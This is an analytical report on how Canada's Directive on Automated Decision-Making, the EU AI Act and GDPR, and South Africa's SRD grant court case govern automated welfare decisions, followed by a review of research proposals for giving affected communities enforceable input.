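Canada's federal government launched its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in March 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020. The directive covers software that makes administrative decisions about people or supports officials who make them. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

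Before a department puts a system into use, it must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that converts the department's answers into a score. The May 2026 version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
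| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. If it earns at least 80 per cent of those points, it deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the impact level: Level I up to 25 per cent, Level II up to 50, Level III up to 75, and Level IV above that.

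Suppose a department gets 90 risk points for software that assesses disability claims, which is 53 per cent of the maximum and puts the software at Level III. If the department also gets 62 mitigation points, just over 80 per cent of the maximum, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and the software drops to Level II.

The weights in this score are value judgements, as they were in lung allocation. Questions about data can add more points than all of the system's possible effects on people's rights, health and income. A system with maximum points for impact and type of decision, and none elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36 per cent, which is only Level II. A real system with such serious effects would score points in other areas too, but it would need about 26 more to reach Level III. Departments are also instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer.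 This is cautious for mitigation questions, but for risk questions it makes a system look safer than it would if the department knew of a risk.

### What each level requires

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets duties for each level. The main ones in the April 2023 text are listed below.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
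| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Same as Level III |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least two experts | Same as Level III |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

A department can also satisfy the peer review duty by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. At the lowest level, it need only publish a general explanation of common results. At the higher levels, it must give a client an individual explanation whenever it refuses a benefit or service. At every level, it must tell clients about any recourse available to them, but the directive does not create a new appeal.

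The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* describes the aims as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. Peer review and human involvement still depend on the impact level, so the discount in the disability example could remove the requirement that a person make the final decision.

Four of the mitigation questions concern consultation: whom the department consulted, at what stage, whether those people raised concerns, and how the department will deal with their feedback. The people consulted may be clients or groups that represent them, but also federal colleagues. The four questions are worth 10 points in total. The other mitigation questions are worth 67 and the discount requires only 62, so a department can consult nobody and still get it. The 2023 text requires departments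 to consult lawyers and, from Level II, expert reviewers, but not the people whom the system will assess.

Timing weakens consultation further. Departments should complete the assessment when design begins and again before the system goes into use, but they publish the later version as final, when they have already built the software.

No score prohibits a system. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, could refuse to approve a Level IV system, and the head of the department could refuse a Level III system. The affected community has no such power. If a department ignores the directive, the Treasury Board decides the consequences.

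### A benefit system under the directive

The Government of Canada has published an assessment of a machine-learning model for Employment Insurance, which pays people who have lost their jobs. The model picks out cases that are likely to have a significant impact on claimants or the programme, so that officers can focus on them. The department also does random manual spot checks.

This aim involves a value conflict. One case may matter because the programme has underpaid a claimant who is short of rent, and another because the department wants to recover an overpayment. An officer who spends an hour on one case can't spend it on the other. In 2023 the government added questions about the reasons for automation to the assessment, including one about trade-offs between clients' interests and the programme's objectives. A candid answer would show the public how the department ranks the two.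 Claimants would have a say in that ranking only if the department chose to ask them.

If the model were at Level II, the department would need one expert reviewer and a plain-language notice. At Level III, it would also need a second reviewer, approval from the department's head, and a person to make each final decision. But requiring a person to make the final decision offers limited protection when a model sorts the queue. Officers may decide every case at the top, while a claimant near the bottom presumably waits even though no officer decided that the case could wait. The spot checks may help this claimant more, because a random sample can include important cases that the model ranked low.

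### Whether departments comply

There is little public evidence on compliance. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply. That deadline has passed, but a published assessment shows only that one department filled in the form for one system.

In November 2025 the Canadian government launched a register of its AI systems, which it described as an early version with basic features. Staff compiled it from existing sources, including published assessments, access to information requests and answers to questions in Parliament. A system that a department had neither assessed nor disclosed might not appear, so the register can't show what share of systems comply. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the register, notes that a system's behaviour can also depend on undocumented office routines, data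 flows and internal rules.

### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires some operators to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. High-risk systems include those that help authorities decide who can get essential public benefits. The duty applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to any operator that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life or health insurance. It does not apply to systems used in critical infrastructure, such as software that manages the electricity supply. Private employers that use AI to choose between job candidates generally do not have this duty either, although recruitment software is on the high-risk list.

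The assessment must describe:

- how the operator will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what specific harm they might suffer
- how staff will oversee it
- what the operator will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The operator then sends the results to the national authority that supervises the market for AI. The operator must update the assessment when circumstances change. In similar cases, it can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the system's developer. Public authorities must also put a summary of the assessment in an EU database, most of which is open to the public.

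Listing who might be harmed could well expose a value conflict. If Amsterdam had assessed its welfare check this way, it would have had to write down how a needless investigation affects an applicant. But Article 27 does not require the city to ask applicants about this. The Act mentions consultation in a recital, an introductory passage that explains the law without creating duties. It says that operators "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. The European Parliament's 2023 draft would have required most operators to involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible and allow six weeks for replies.

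Article 27 also requires operators to notify the authorities of their assessment, but not to wait for approval. Authorities can restrict or withdraw a dangerous system under other parts of the Act. Amsterdam had already done much of what the article requires, and had also consulted welfare recipients. It could have filed an adequate assessment and continued after the Participation Council told it to stop.

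These duties do not yet apply. The Act originally set them to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU then amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments were in force by late July and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's main high-risk list. Older systems may have longer. Before the amendments passed, Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* noted that high-risk systems used by public authorities would still have until 2 August 2030.

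The Omnibus kept the assessment but made it easier to combine with the one that EU privacy law already requires, which operators may now refer to. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, fears that this shortcut could narrow the assessment to data protection. A welfare system can keep everyone's data secure and still refuse benefits to people who are entitled to them. On consultation, however, the privacy law is the stronger of the two. It creates a duty by saying that operators "shall" seek the views of the people concerned, although the qualification "where appropriate" leaves a large loophole.

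### Explanation, human review and contestation in Europe

The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to face a decision that software makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the person has explicitly consented, if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, or if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. When an operator relies on consent or a contract, it must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

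Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In Amsterdam an employee checked each flagged application before a colleague investigated it, so the city could argue that the software decided nothing by itself. The EU's Court of Justice made this kind of argument harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) lists credit checks and automated aptitude tests for job applicants as typical automated decisions.

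A reviewer who merely confirms the score adds little. In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority published guidance on meaningful human intervention. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, reviewers have to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm does not use. In September the EU's data protection supervisor published a report on common but flawed assumptions about human oversight, which Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) summarises. The report isn't binding, but its concern is consistent with evidence from Allegheny County, where staff were better at noticing scores that were too low than too high.

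Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation, which applies even when a person makes the final decision. If a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the operator to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right's start date is less clear. Article 86 is outside the chapter of high-risk duties that the Omnibus postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, so an operator might argue that it has no effect before December 2027 either.

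The GDPR already entitles people to some information about fully automated decisions. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that an operator must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data in a form they can understand, and that providing a formula alone does not meet this requirement.

With these rights, a tenant whom the rent fund refused might learn that the software had recorded two months of arrears instead of five, and get the decision corrected. If the record was right, the explanation might be that the grant would have reduced the household's risk by only 10 points. The tenant would then know that the fund puts preventing evictions ahead of helping those in most danger. Contesting one decision is a poor way to change that priority, because the reviewer will normally apply the same policy. Data protection authorities have more power, since they can ban an operator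 from processing personal data, but only on grounds found in data protection law. A community's objection to the fund's aims is not in itself such a ground.

### South Africa's distress grant

In the South African case *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), people took their objections to the system itself to court. The case concerned the Social Relief of Distress grant, which the government introduced in May 2020 to help working-age adults through the pandemic and which now pays R370 (about US$23) a month. Judge Leonard Twala's ruling describes how the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) vetted applicants.

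Applicants had to apply online. The agency's software then searched government records on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and home affairs for signs of other support. It also obtained from banks the amount that had entered each applicant's account that month. Anyone who had received more than R624 was ineligible, and if the bank's data conflicted with the government databases, the bank's data prevailed. In *A peak behind South Africa's digitalised grants system*, May (2026) reports that the government contracted commercial banks to carry out these checks.

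The software counted deposits regardless of their purpose. Suppose a woman earns R300 a month from washing clothes, and her sister sends her R400 to buy shoes for the sister's child. The bank check shows R700 and she loses the grant, although she has only R300 to live on.

The databases also contained other errors, because they still listed people whose support had ended. The applicants in the case cited a 2021 report estimating that outdated employment data had led the agency to reject 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. That estimate predates the rules the court examined, but the judge found that the databases were still unreliable. People appealed online and could not submit new evidence, so the woman could not have used a message from her sister to prove what the R400 was for. Roberts (2026) reports that at the later appeal hearing in the case, the applicants cited an error rate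 of 33 per cent in the database checks and a rejection rate of 99 per cent for people's appeals.

When stricter rules took effect in April 2022, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million within a month. The checks do not explain the whole drop, because the South African government also cut the income limit from R595 to R350. It raised the limit to R624 after the Black Sash, a civil society organisation, sued. The government estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes low enough to qualify.

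### The High Court's ruling

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, which organises working-class communities, began the case in July 2023. The Institute says their evidence included sworn statements from 79 grant applicants. The National Treasury replied that public money was scarce, that any sensible benefit system needs safeguards against fraud, and that nothing else could verify incomes as reliably as the bank checks.

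In January 2025, Twala agreed that safeguards were legitimate but ruled against the government on nearly every point. The judge held that income means regular money from work, business or investments, and that financial support means regular money that a person has a legal right to receive, so the sister's R400 would not count. Twala struck down the rules that authorised the bank and database checks, and ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices and new evidence on appeal. The judge also found the income limit and the size of the grant unconstitutional, because the government had let inflation erode both without a good reason. The court left the new amounts to ministers but gave them four months to deliver a plan.

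The ruling exposed a conflict between reaching everyone in need and limiting spending. By having the software treat every deposit as income, the government had largely settled that conflict without saying so. Twala concluded that the state kept using the bank checks in order to reduce the number of recipients and the cost. Jason Brickhill, who represented the applicants, later told the appeal judges that a government that wants fewer recipients should change the eligibility criteria openly.

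The remedy is open to criticism, however. The applicants had offered the court a narrower alternative, in which SASSA would report within six months on how it would correct the bank checks, and would ignore their results until the court was satisfied. Twala instead struck down both kinds of check, which would leave SASSA with only an applicant's own declaration and a questionnaire until the government wrote new rules. The Treasury had warned that without bank checks the grant would in effect go to everyone. Yet by its own account it does not use such checks for other means-tested grants.

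The court also did not object to automation itself. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley reads the case as a call for caution and monitoring, since automated decisions are not inherently unlawful. The system at issue used fairly simple rules, but Gaffley expects the same risks wherever governments use AI to make such decisions.

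### The appeal

Twala gave the government leave to appeal because of the case's complexity and seriousness, according to GroundUp's *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. At the hearing, described in GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the Treasury said that the expansion the applicants wanted could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, and that the High Court had intruded on the government's power to set budgets. Counsel for SASSA said that having staff process the roughly 15 million people on the system would cause "administrative paralysis".

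Brickhill answered that applying at an office would be an extra option for the minority who could not apply online. The applicants mainly wanted modest increases closer to inflation, and the R20 rise in 2024 had cost about R2 billion, less than 1 per cent of spending on social assistance. The judges pressed the government on why people who cannot afford a phone should have to apply online.

The court had still not ruled on 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). An appeal normally suspends a court's order in South Africa, and SASSA was still checking bank accounts every month when the judges heard the case. About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028. The lawsuit has also delayed a possible replacement, because the Treasury insisted that the social development department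 wait for the judgment before taking its policy on basic income support further.

A court can order an operator to stop, but more than three years after the case began, this court has not stopped the checks. The case also depended on a constitutional right to social assistance, which many countries lack, and on organisations with lawyers. The 79 people who gave statements could reject the whole method of vetting in court, an opportunity survey respondents rarely get. But their experiences served as evidence for a judge, and the order gives grant recipients no role in designing what comes next.

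### Procedural duties and self-assessment

Impact assessments have an advantage over lawsuits because they come before the harm and apply to systems that nobody has the money to challenge. They also don't require people to agree on values first. An operator only has to state what it is doing, to whom and why, and others can then argue about it. Twala quotes an earlier Constitutional Court judgment about free water in Johannesburg that supports this. The city kept revising its policy during the case, and the court thought that having to justify the policy in public had improved it. A duty to give reasons in advance might achieve some of this without a trial.

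Filling in the forms may also change how designers think. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) had students complete Canada's questionnaire or one of two others for imaginary AI systems, and found preliminary evidence that this changed how they saw the risks. But the students had no budget or deadline to protect and were not asked to cancel a project, so the finding may not apply to working designers.

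Critics object that operators assess themselves. In Canada, the senior official responsible for the programme is also responsible for the assessment, and a higher score means more work for that official. Peer review is a partial check, but under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, departments choose their own reviewers, and at Level II a single expert from another government body is enough. In the EU, assessments go to an outside authority, which is better, but the operator still decides which harms to list.

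Independent reviewers would make the answers more reliable, but operators would still not have to act on them. SASSA kept using its bank check even though, according to Twala, it had already described the check as a blunt instrument in its own reports.

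## Proposals for giving community input lasting force

Operators can disregard advice even more easily than their own findings. Amsterdam continued its welfare check after the Participation Council told it to stop, and the OPTN's Board overruled its Lung Committee. Neither operator broke a rule. Several researchers have proposed ways to make community input harder to disregard, though most have not been put into practice.

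### Objections that send builders back to the start

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, which distinguishes uncertain values from indeterminate ones, also gives developers a framework that divides the development of an AI system into four activities. Each activity leaves a gap that technical work cannot close, so Dobbe and colleagues want affected people to have a way to respond at that point.

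| Activity | The gap | How affected people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: agreeing what the problem is and whom the system serves | Builders need to include enough people but still reach a decision | Supporters and opponents negotiate the requirements, the roles and the way of deciding |
| Featurization: choosing what the model can represent | The model may leave out something important or represent it badly | People challenge the assumptions and can have features removed |
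| Optimization: setting the objective and tuning the model | A model can meet its written specification and still fail in use | Builders test it against concerns that people have raised |
| Integration: putting the system to work | People may be unable to leave the system or to change it | People can make proposals, get regular answers and withdraw |

Suppose the rent fund's model predicts court eviction orders very accurately. It passes verification, a check against the written specification, but fails validation, a check of how it performs in use, because it misses tenants who move out when they get the landlord's first letter.

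For the last activity, Dobbe and colleagues use the economist Albert Hirschman's terms "exit" (leaving a service you dislike) and "voice" (trying to change it). Subscribers to a streaming service can usually do both, but a household that withdraws from the rent fund loses its chance of a grant, so in practice it has only voice.

Developers already collect feedback, but Dobbe and colleagues argue that each common method is incomplete. They link the methods to philosophical views of vague concepts. On one view, an exact number of grains makes a heap, and we simply don't know the number. Developers who study people's behaviour to learn their preferences treat values in the same way, as something more data can reveal. Others think no single scale can capture human values, and they favour refusal, such as a campaign against facial recognition. But refusal alone doesn't settle what should replace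 the system. A third group thinks a concept's meaning depends on the community using it. They tend to rely on fairness measures, but somebody still has to decide whose meaning of fairness counts.

Dobbe and colleagues add dissent to these methods, drawing on Elizabeth Anderson's account of democracy, in which citizens who object to a law give lawmakers evidence that it may need amending or repealing. An objection to a scoring system can likewise be evidence that the system may need changing. Suppose 95 tenants answer a survey about weights, and five write that court records miss people like them. Those five have found the fault, and under the framework, the builders would go back to the specification and reconsider the label. If people still cannot agree on what the model should represent, the builders should remain open to not building it.

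But an objection doesn't prove that the specification is wrong. Landlords might object to the city counting their letters, for example. Dobbe and colleagues have no rule for separating sound objections from self-interested ones, and rely on the builders' judgement. They do say that builders must settle in advance anything that would prevent the system from working, and leave the rest for affected people to evaluate.

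Dobbe and colleagues do not test their conceptual framework on a system. They recognise that developers have limited power inside their own organisations, and they call for democratic oversight with "the teeth" to respond to problems. They do not specify who should provide this oversight.

### Contesting decisions, and contesting rules

In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) defines contestability as a property that keeps an AI system open to human intervention throughout its life. Supporters of contestable AI by design want developers to design a system from the start so that people can challenge it, rather than add an appeal form once it is running.

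Yurrita Semperena's interviews about software that detects illegal holiday rentals suggest that people rarely contest a decision alone. They depend on officials and third parties to help them understand it and to support them. A right of appeal that each person must exercise alone will therefore probably favour people with good connections.

In an online experiment, Yurrita Semperena found that explanations and a chance to appeal made decisions seem fairer. Human oversight had no such effect in the experiment, although a later study in the same thesis found that human intervention did help. These results concern how fair a process seems, which an operator could improve by offering an appeal that almost never succeeds, like the one South Africa's grant applicants described in court.

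An appeal also challenges only one decision. Mayer (2025), in *Infrastructuring Contestability*, wants communities to shape the rules before the software decides anything. The design works as follows:

1. A community writes a value profile, a file that software can read. It can contain preferences, rights and duties. One of Mayer's examples is a rule that cancelling a subscription must not take more steps than signing up, which a program can check by counting.
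2. Each user chooses which profiles to activate, and can use one for reading news and another for a family chat.
3. The platform adapts to the active profiles. When profiles conflict, it applies rules that it has set in advance and made public.
4. Every profile must respect meta-rules that no community can change, such as human rights and existing law. Mayer wants a broad democratic process to establish them.

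Members who disagree with their community's profile can copy it, change it, and form a new community around it, as programmers do when they fork open-source software.

### The tenants' association writes a profile

Suppose a tenants' association objects to the score that ranks households for rent grants. Its members want the model to give a landlord's letter the same weight as a court order, so they write this into a value profile.

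Mayer's second step doesn't work for the rent fund, which needs one ranking for everybody. A news feed can follow each reader's own profile. If applicants to the fund could choose, household A would activate a profile that puts danger first, and household B one that puts prevention first.

Mayer's example of predictive policing is a better fit. A police department would have to publish a profile of its priorities, with weights such as 10 for violent crime and 1 for minor infractions. Anyone could then test software against that profile before the department bought it. Similarly, the housing office would publish how much weight it gives a letter and a court order, and the association could show where the office's priorities differ from its own.

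The office would still need a rule for combining profiles, and Mayer does not propose a specific one. Suppose one group gives danger a weight of 0.6 and another gives it 0.15. If the office averages the two profiles, the weight is 0.375, which is above one third, so household A gets the last grant. If the second group then splits into two communities that both keep 0.15, the average of the three profiles is 0.30 and household B gets the grant, even though nobody has changed their mind about danger.

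The office could prevent this by counting members instead of profiles, but then a small group, such as disabled tenants, would have almost no influence. Mayer recognises that large, well-funded communities could dominate small ones and says minorities need protection, but does not explain how to provide it.

Forking also gives tenants less power than it gives programmers, who can leave a project with a working copy of the software. Tenants who leave take only a file, and the city still controls the 200 grants.

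Mayer presents all this as a research programme and has not built a working version.

### The same objection in a participation ledger

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a ledger that links what people contribute to what developers change. The tenants' association would first enter a contribution, such as 40 past cases of families who left home after a letter but before any hearing. The entry would record who supplied the cases, what the families consented to, how long the city may keep the data, and what it paid. The families might let the city test the model on their cases but not train it on them.

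Suppose the developers agree to add landlords' letters to the training data. They record this change and link it to the contribution that prompted it. They also turn the complaint into a test they can repeat on later versions. A model passes if at least 30 of the 40 families score high enough for a grant. The number was 12 with the old model and is 33 with the new one, so the new model passes.

Six months later, the supplier delivers an update, and only 18 families score high enough. A steward authorised to act for the community can now issue a capability voucher, a formal request to pause a function or attach conditions to its use. If the city honours the request, the updated score stays out of use until the developers repair it and it passes the test. The families also earn participation credits because their cases revealed the fault. The city could convert these credits into payments if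 it had adopted a policy for doing so.

To discourage tampering, each entry includes a hash, a short code computed from its contents. Entries can also include the previous entry's hash, which links them in a chain. If someone rewrites an old entry, the hashes no longer match, and an auditor can detect the change.

Mushkani's example is a tool that generates images for planning consultations and leaves out wheelchair-accessible paths. Pausing that tool would inconvenience a workshop, but a pause in the rent score could delay grants for people about to lose their homes. The housing office would therefore need a fallback, such as the previous version of the model.

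Mushkani has written a format for the ledger's entries and checked that sample entries fit it, but reports no use of the ledger in a public agency. Mushkani also examined the published documents of four participatory projects in urban planning. Three described recruitment in enough detail for a ledger entry, but only one described payment in enough detail. None fully documented which contributions led to which changes. Mushkani had co-written papers about three of the four projects, so this is partly a criticism of Mushkani's own work. The teams may have done more than the documents record, but outsiders could not check this.

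### If nobody acts

Both designs depend on people taking action after the tenants have objected.

| Design | Required action | Who must act | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value profiles | Publish the priorities behind the score | Housing office | Tenants cannot compare the office's priorities with their own |
| Value profiles | Resolve conflicts between profiles | Housing office, under rules set in advance | The existing ranking continues |
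| Ledger | Respond to the tenants' entry | Housing office and its developers | The entry remains with no change linked to it |
| Ledger | Repeat the test after an update | Whoever runs evaluations | The fault goes unnoticed |
| Ledger | Pause the score after a failed test | Steward, then housing office | The faulty version keeps ranking households |

Mayer wants independent bodies to audit platforms, but sets no deadline or penalty for an operator that ignores a profile. Mushkani's fields for a contribution cover consent and payment, but not a date by which the operator must reply. Amsterdam's new Advisory Council works to a deadline, but the deadline applies to the advisers.

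With the ledger, tenants can benefit from inaction if they get a condition in place early enough. A voucher can require the model to pass certain tests before the city activates it. An update that failed them would stay out of use even if no steward noticed. Without the condition, the update would go live unless somebody stopped it. As with the high-risk label in Allegheny County, the default matters most when people are busy or would rather avoid a dispute.

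Mushkani also offers a model clause for supplier contracts, under which a supplier is in breach if it does not deliver a ledger export with every release. The export must show which vouchers are active and whether anyone has enforced them. But a supplier could comply by accurately reporting that the city had ignored a voucher, and the clause does not oblige the city to pause anything.

Some tenants may object to the fund altogether and want the city to cap rents. They could enter this demand in the ledger, but developers can't write a test for it or meet it by changing the model. The entry might still help, because a councillor could see how many people had asked for a rent cap and received no answer.

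### Letting the public choose among models

Both designs assume that people outside a development team can make useful decisions about software. Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, using a hypothetical system that would predict whether low-income Americans have public health insurance. They recruited 517 people, mostly through a music research website, where participants first played a game of spotting AI-made songs.

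In four questions about building the model, participants chose which of nine racial and ethnic groups' records to keep, whether to use race and sex as features, how to process income, and whether the model should be simple or complex. There are 511 ways to keep at least one of the nine groups, and the other questions had four, four and two options, so there were 511 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 16,352 possible models. The researchers trained all of them. Four more questions covered how to evaluate the model.

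About half the participants chose to keep every racial group. By comparison, an earlier review found that 38 of 59 studies using a well-known dataset on criminal defendants excluded some racial groups. The participants' most popular model also came close to the best available trade-off between predictive performance and equal results across racial groups.

However, the second most popular choice was to keep only White people's records. Simson and colleagues think their introduction to the question may have influenced this choice. Participants were also somewhat more likely to keep a group's records if they belonged to it, so the result depends partly on who takes part.

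Participants split almost evenly over how to measure fairness. One option was to compare the share of insured people in each group that the model identified. The other was to compare how often its "insured" predictions were correct for each group. Amsterdam had to make a similar choice for its welfare check. Simson and colleagues could report results for both measures, but if an operator had to pick one, a few votes would decide which.

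They suggest that public input could instead rule out unacceptable options, leaving developers to choose among the rest. This would suit the tenants' association, which objects to one label. But the researchers would need to ask participants directly which options they find unacceptable, because people who don't select an option have not necessarily rejected it. None of the eight questions covered whether anyone should build the system at all.

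### Turning residents' worries into requirements

In *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026) consulted people about an app they are planning, which would estimate a home's wildfire risk partly from photographs taken by residents. Before anyone had trained a model, they showed sketches of the app to 30 people in Los Angeles County, seven of whom also attended a 90-minute online town hall.

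Two thirds said they were likely to use the app. Of the 28 people who answered a question about concerns, 18 selected privacy or data security. The main obstacle to following the app's advice was cost, which 19 of 29 chose.

The researchers turned the findings into a table they call the AI Value Map. It has nine rows, each with a value, the evidence for it, design requirements, and what might happen if developers ignored them. In the privacy row, the evidence includes the 18 responses about data security. The requirements are to explain how the app uses data before anyone uploads a photograph, let residents delete their data, and share nothing with third parties without separate consent.

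A reader can therefore trace each requirement back to what residents said, which was rarely possible in the four projects Mushkani examined. But the researchers wrote the requirements themselves and have yet to refine them with residents. This matters most where residents disagreed. Some hoped a good report would help them keep their home insurance, while others feared insurers would use the data against them. The researchers, rather than the residents, chose what seems a sensible compromise, in which the app would have no connection to insurers by default but residents could export their own records.

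The survey also missed part of what people meant by fairness. About 77 per cent rated the proposed app somewhat or very fair across neighbourhoods, but participants in the town hall raised risks from vacant lots and neighbours who do not maintain their property. A photograph of one house may not show either, so an app that treated every photograph identically could still be unfair by their standard.

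The fires of January 2025 prompted the study, and Hosseini and colleagues specifically encouraged people from Altadena, Pasadena and Pacific Palisades to take part. Three participants lived in Pasadena and none in the other two places. Most participants had never had to evacuate or suffered property damage from a wildfire. The researchers plan to involve more people from those communities and to build a prototype. Until then, no one can tell whether the requirements can be met within a limited budget.

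### Values that people cannot agree to write down

A community may not have a set of values ready to put in a file. In *Power Dynamics and Value Conflicts in Designing and Maintaining Socio-Technical Algorithmic Processes*, Park, Karahalios and colleagues (2022) studied how SIGCHI, an association for researchers in human-computer interaction, selects student volunteers for its conferences. A weighted, partly random algorithm proposes the volunteers, and the organisers then adjust its selection. The researchers interviewed 24 community members in various roles.

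Participants saw the algorithm as a check on the organisers' power, whereas many people in Allegheny County hoped staff would act as a check on the algorithm. A community's preference probably depends on whether it trusts the algorithm or the people involved less.

Park and colleagues asked participants to help design the algorithm, but the participants could not agree on which values it should prioritise, or even on what counts as a value. A value profile needs answers to both questions. Many of the participants belong to the field of human-computer interaction, so a tenants' association is unlikely to find the task easier. If its members see danger and prevention as on a par, in Chang's sense, any weight they enter would misrepresent their view.

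Tests in Mushkani's ledger can be less rigid, because people can judge the results against written criteria. Tenants could not easily express "treat applicants with respect" as a number in a profile, but a panel could read a sample of refusal letters and judge whether they are respectful. The panel members would still have to agree on the criteria.

Park's participants suggested value transparency, in which an operator explains why it made a decision rather than how. The housing office might have to state that it puts preventing more evictions ahead of helping the households in most danger. Tenants could dispute that priority without understanding the model. Value transparency wouldn't force the office to change its mind, but it wouldn't require the tenants to agree on a profile first.

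### Who speaks for the tenants, and who pays

The ledger gives stewards considerable power, so organised groups have a reason to seek the role. Landlords could form a residents' association, and a tenants' association could speak mainly for its longest-standing members. If the city chooses the stewards, it may prefer organisations that rarely complain, especially if it also funds them.

Mushkani proposes several safeguards against people who submit poor tests to earn credits. The city could limit the number of credits, check the quality of tests, and pay only for those that remain useful over several releases. These safeguards would do little to stop a group that wants influence instead of money. Tests from different groups could also conflict. Suppose one group's test requires at least 30 of the 200 monthly grants to go to households that have only a landlord's letter, and another group's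 test requires at least 180 to go to households with a court date. No model can pass both, because that would take 210 grants. Mushkani does not give a rule for resolving such conflicts, so the city would need to negotiate, hold a vote, or make the decision itself. Old tests could also tie the city to the priorities of people who have since moved away.

Participation takes time too. In the study by Simson and colleagues, visitors completed only 375 of 1,403 sessions, or 27 per cent. Fewer people gave up than this suggests, because reloading the page started a new session, but the task was also far shorter than monitoring a live system. If the rent fund's supplier updated its model every month, a steward would have to review the results 12 times a year. Hosseini and colleagues gave each participant a $20 gift card, and a sample entry in Mushkani's ledger shows a payment of 50 Canadian dollars.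 Credits could provide continuing income, but they might pressure people who need the money to accept terms they dislike.

Tenants may also fear that their landlords will find out about their complaints. Mushkani would let them use pseudonyms and would keep sensitive material outside the ledger. These protections make it harder for auditors to verify the entries, and a permanent record can conflict with a person's right to withdraw. Mushkani leaves each operator to decide how to balance these aims.

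Operators have their own reasons to avoid a ledger, since a complete record of ignored objections would be useful to journalists and to lawyers suing the city. The hashes reveal changes to existing entries, but not objections that staff never entered. Mushkani identifies such omissions as a primary risk and suggests that stewards could co-sign changes or block releases that lack the right links. But the city would have to give them that authority, and it could instead fill in every field while changing very little.

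A legislature could require operators to keep such a ledger and honor its vouchers. Neither Canada's directive nor Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires anything close to this.
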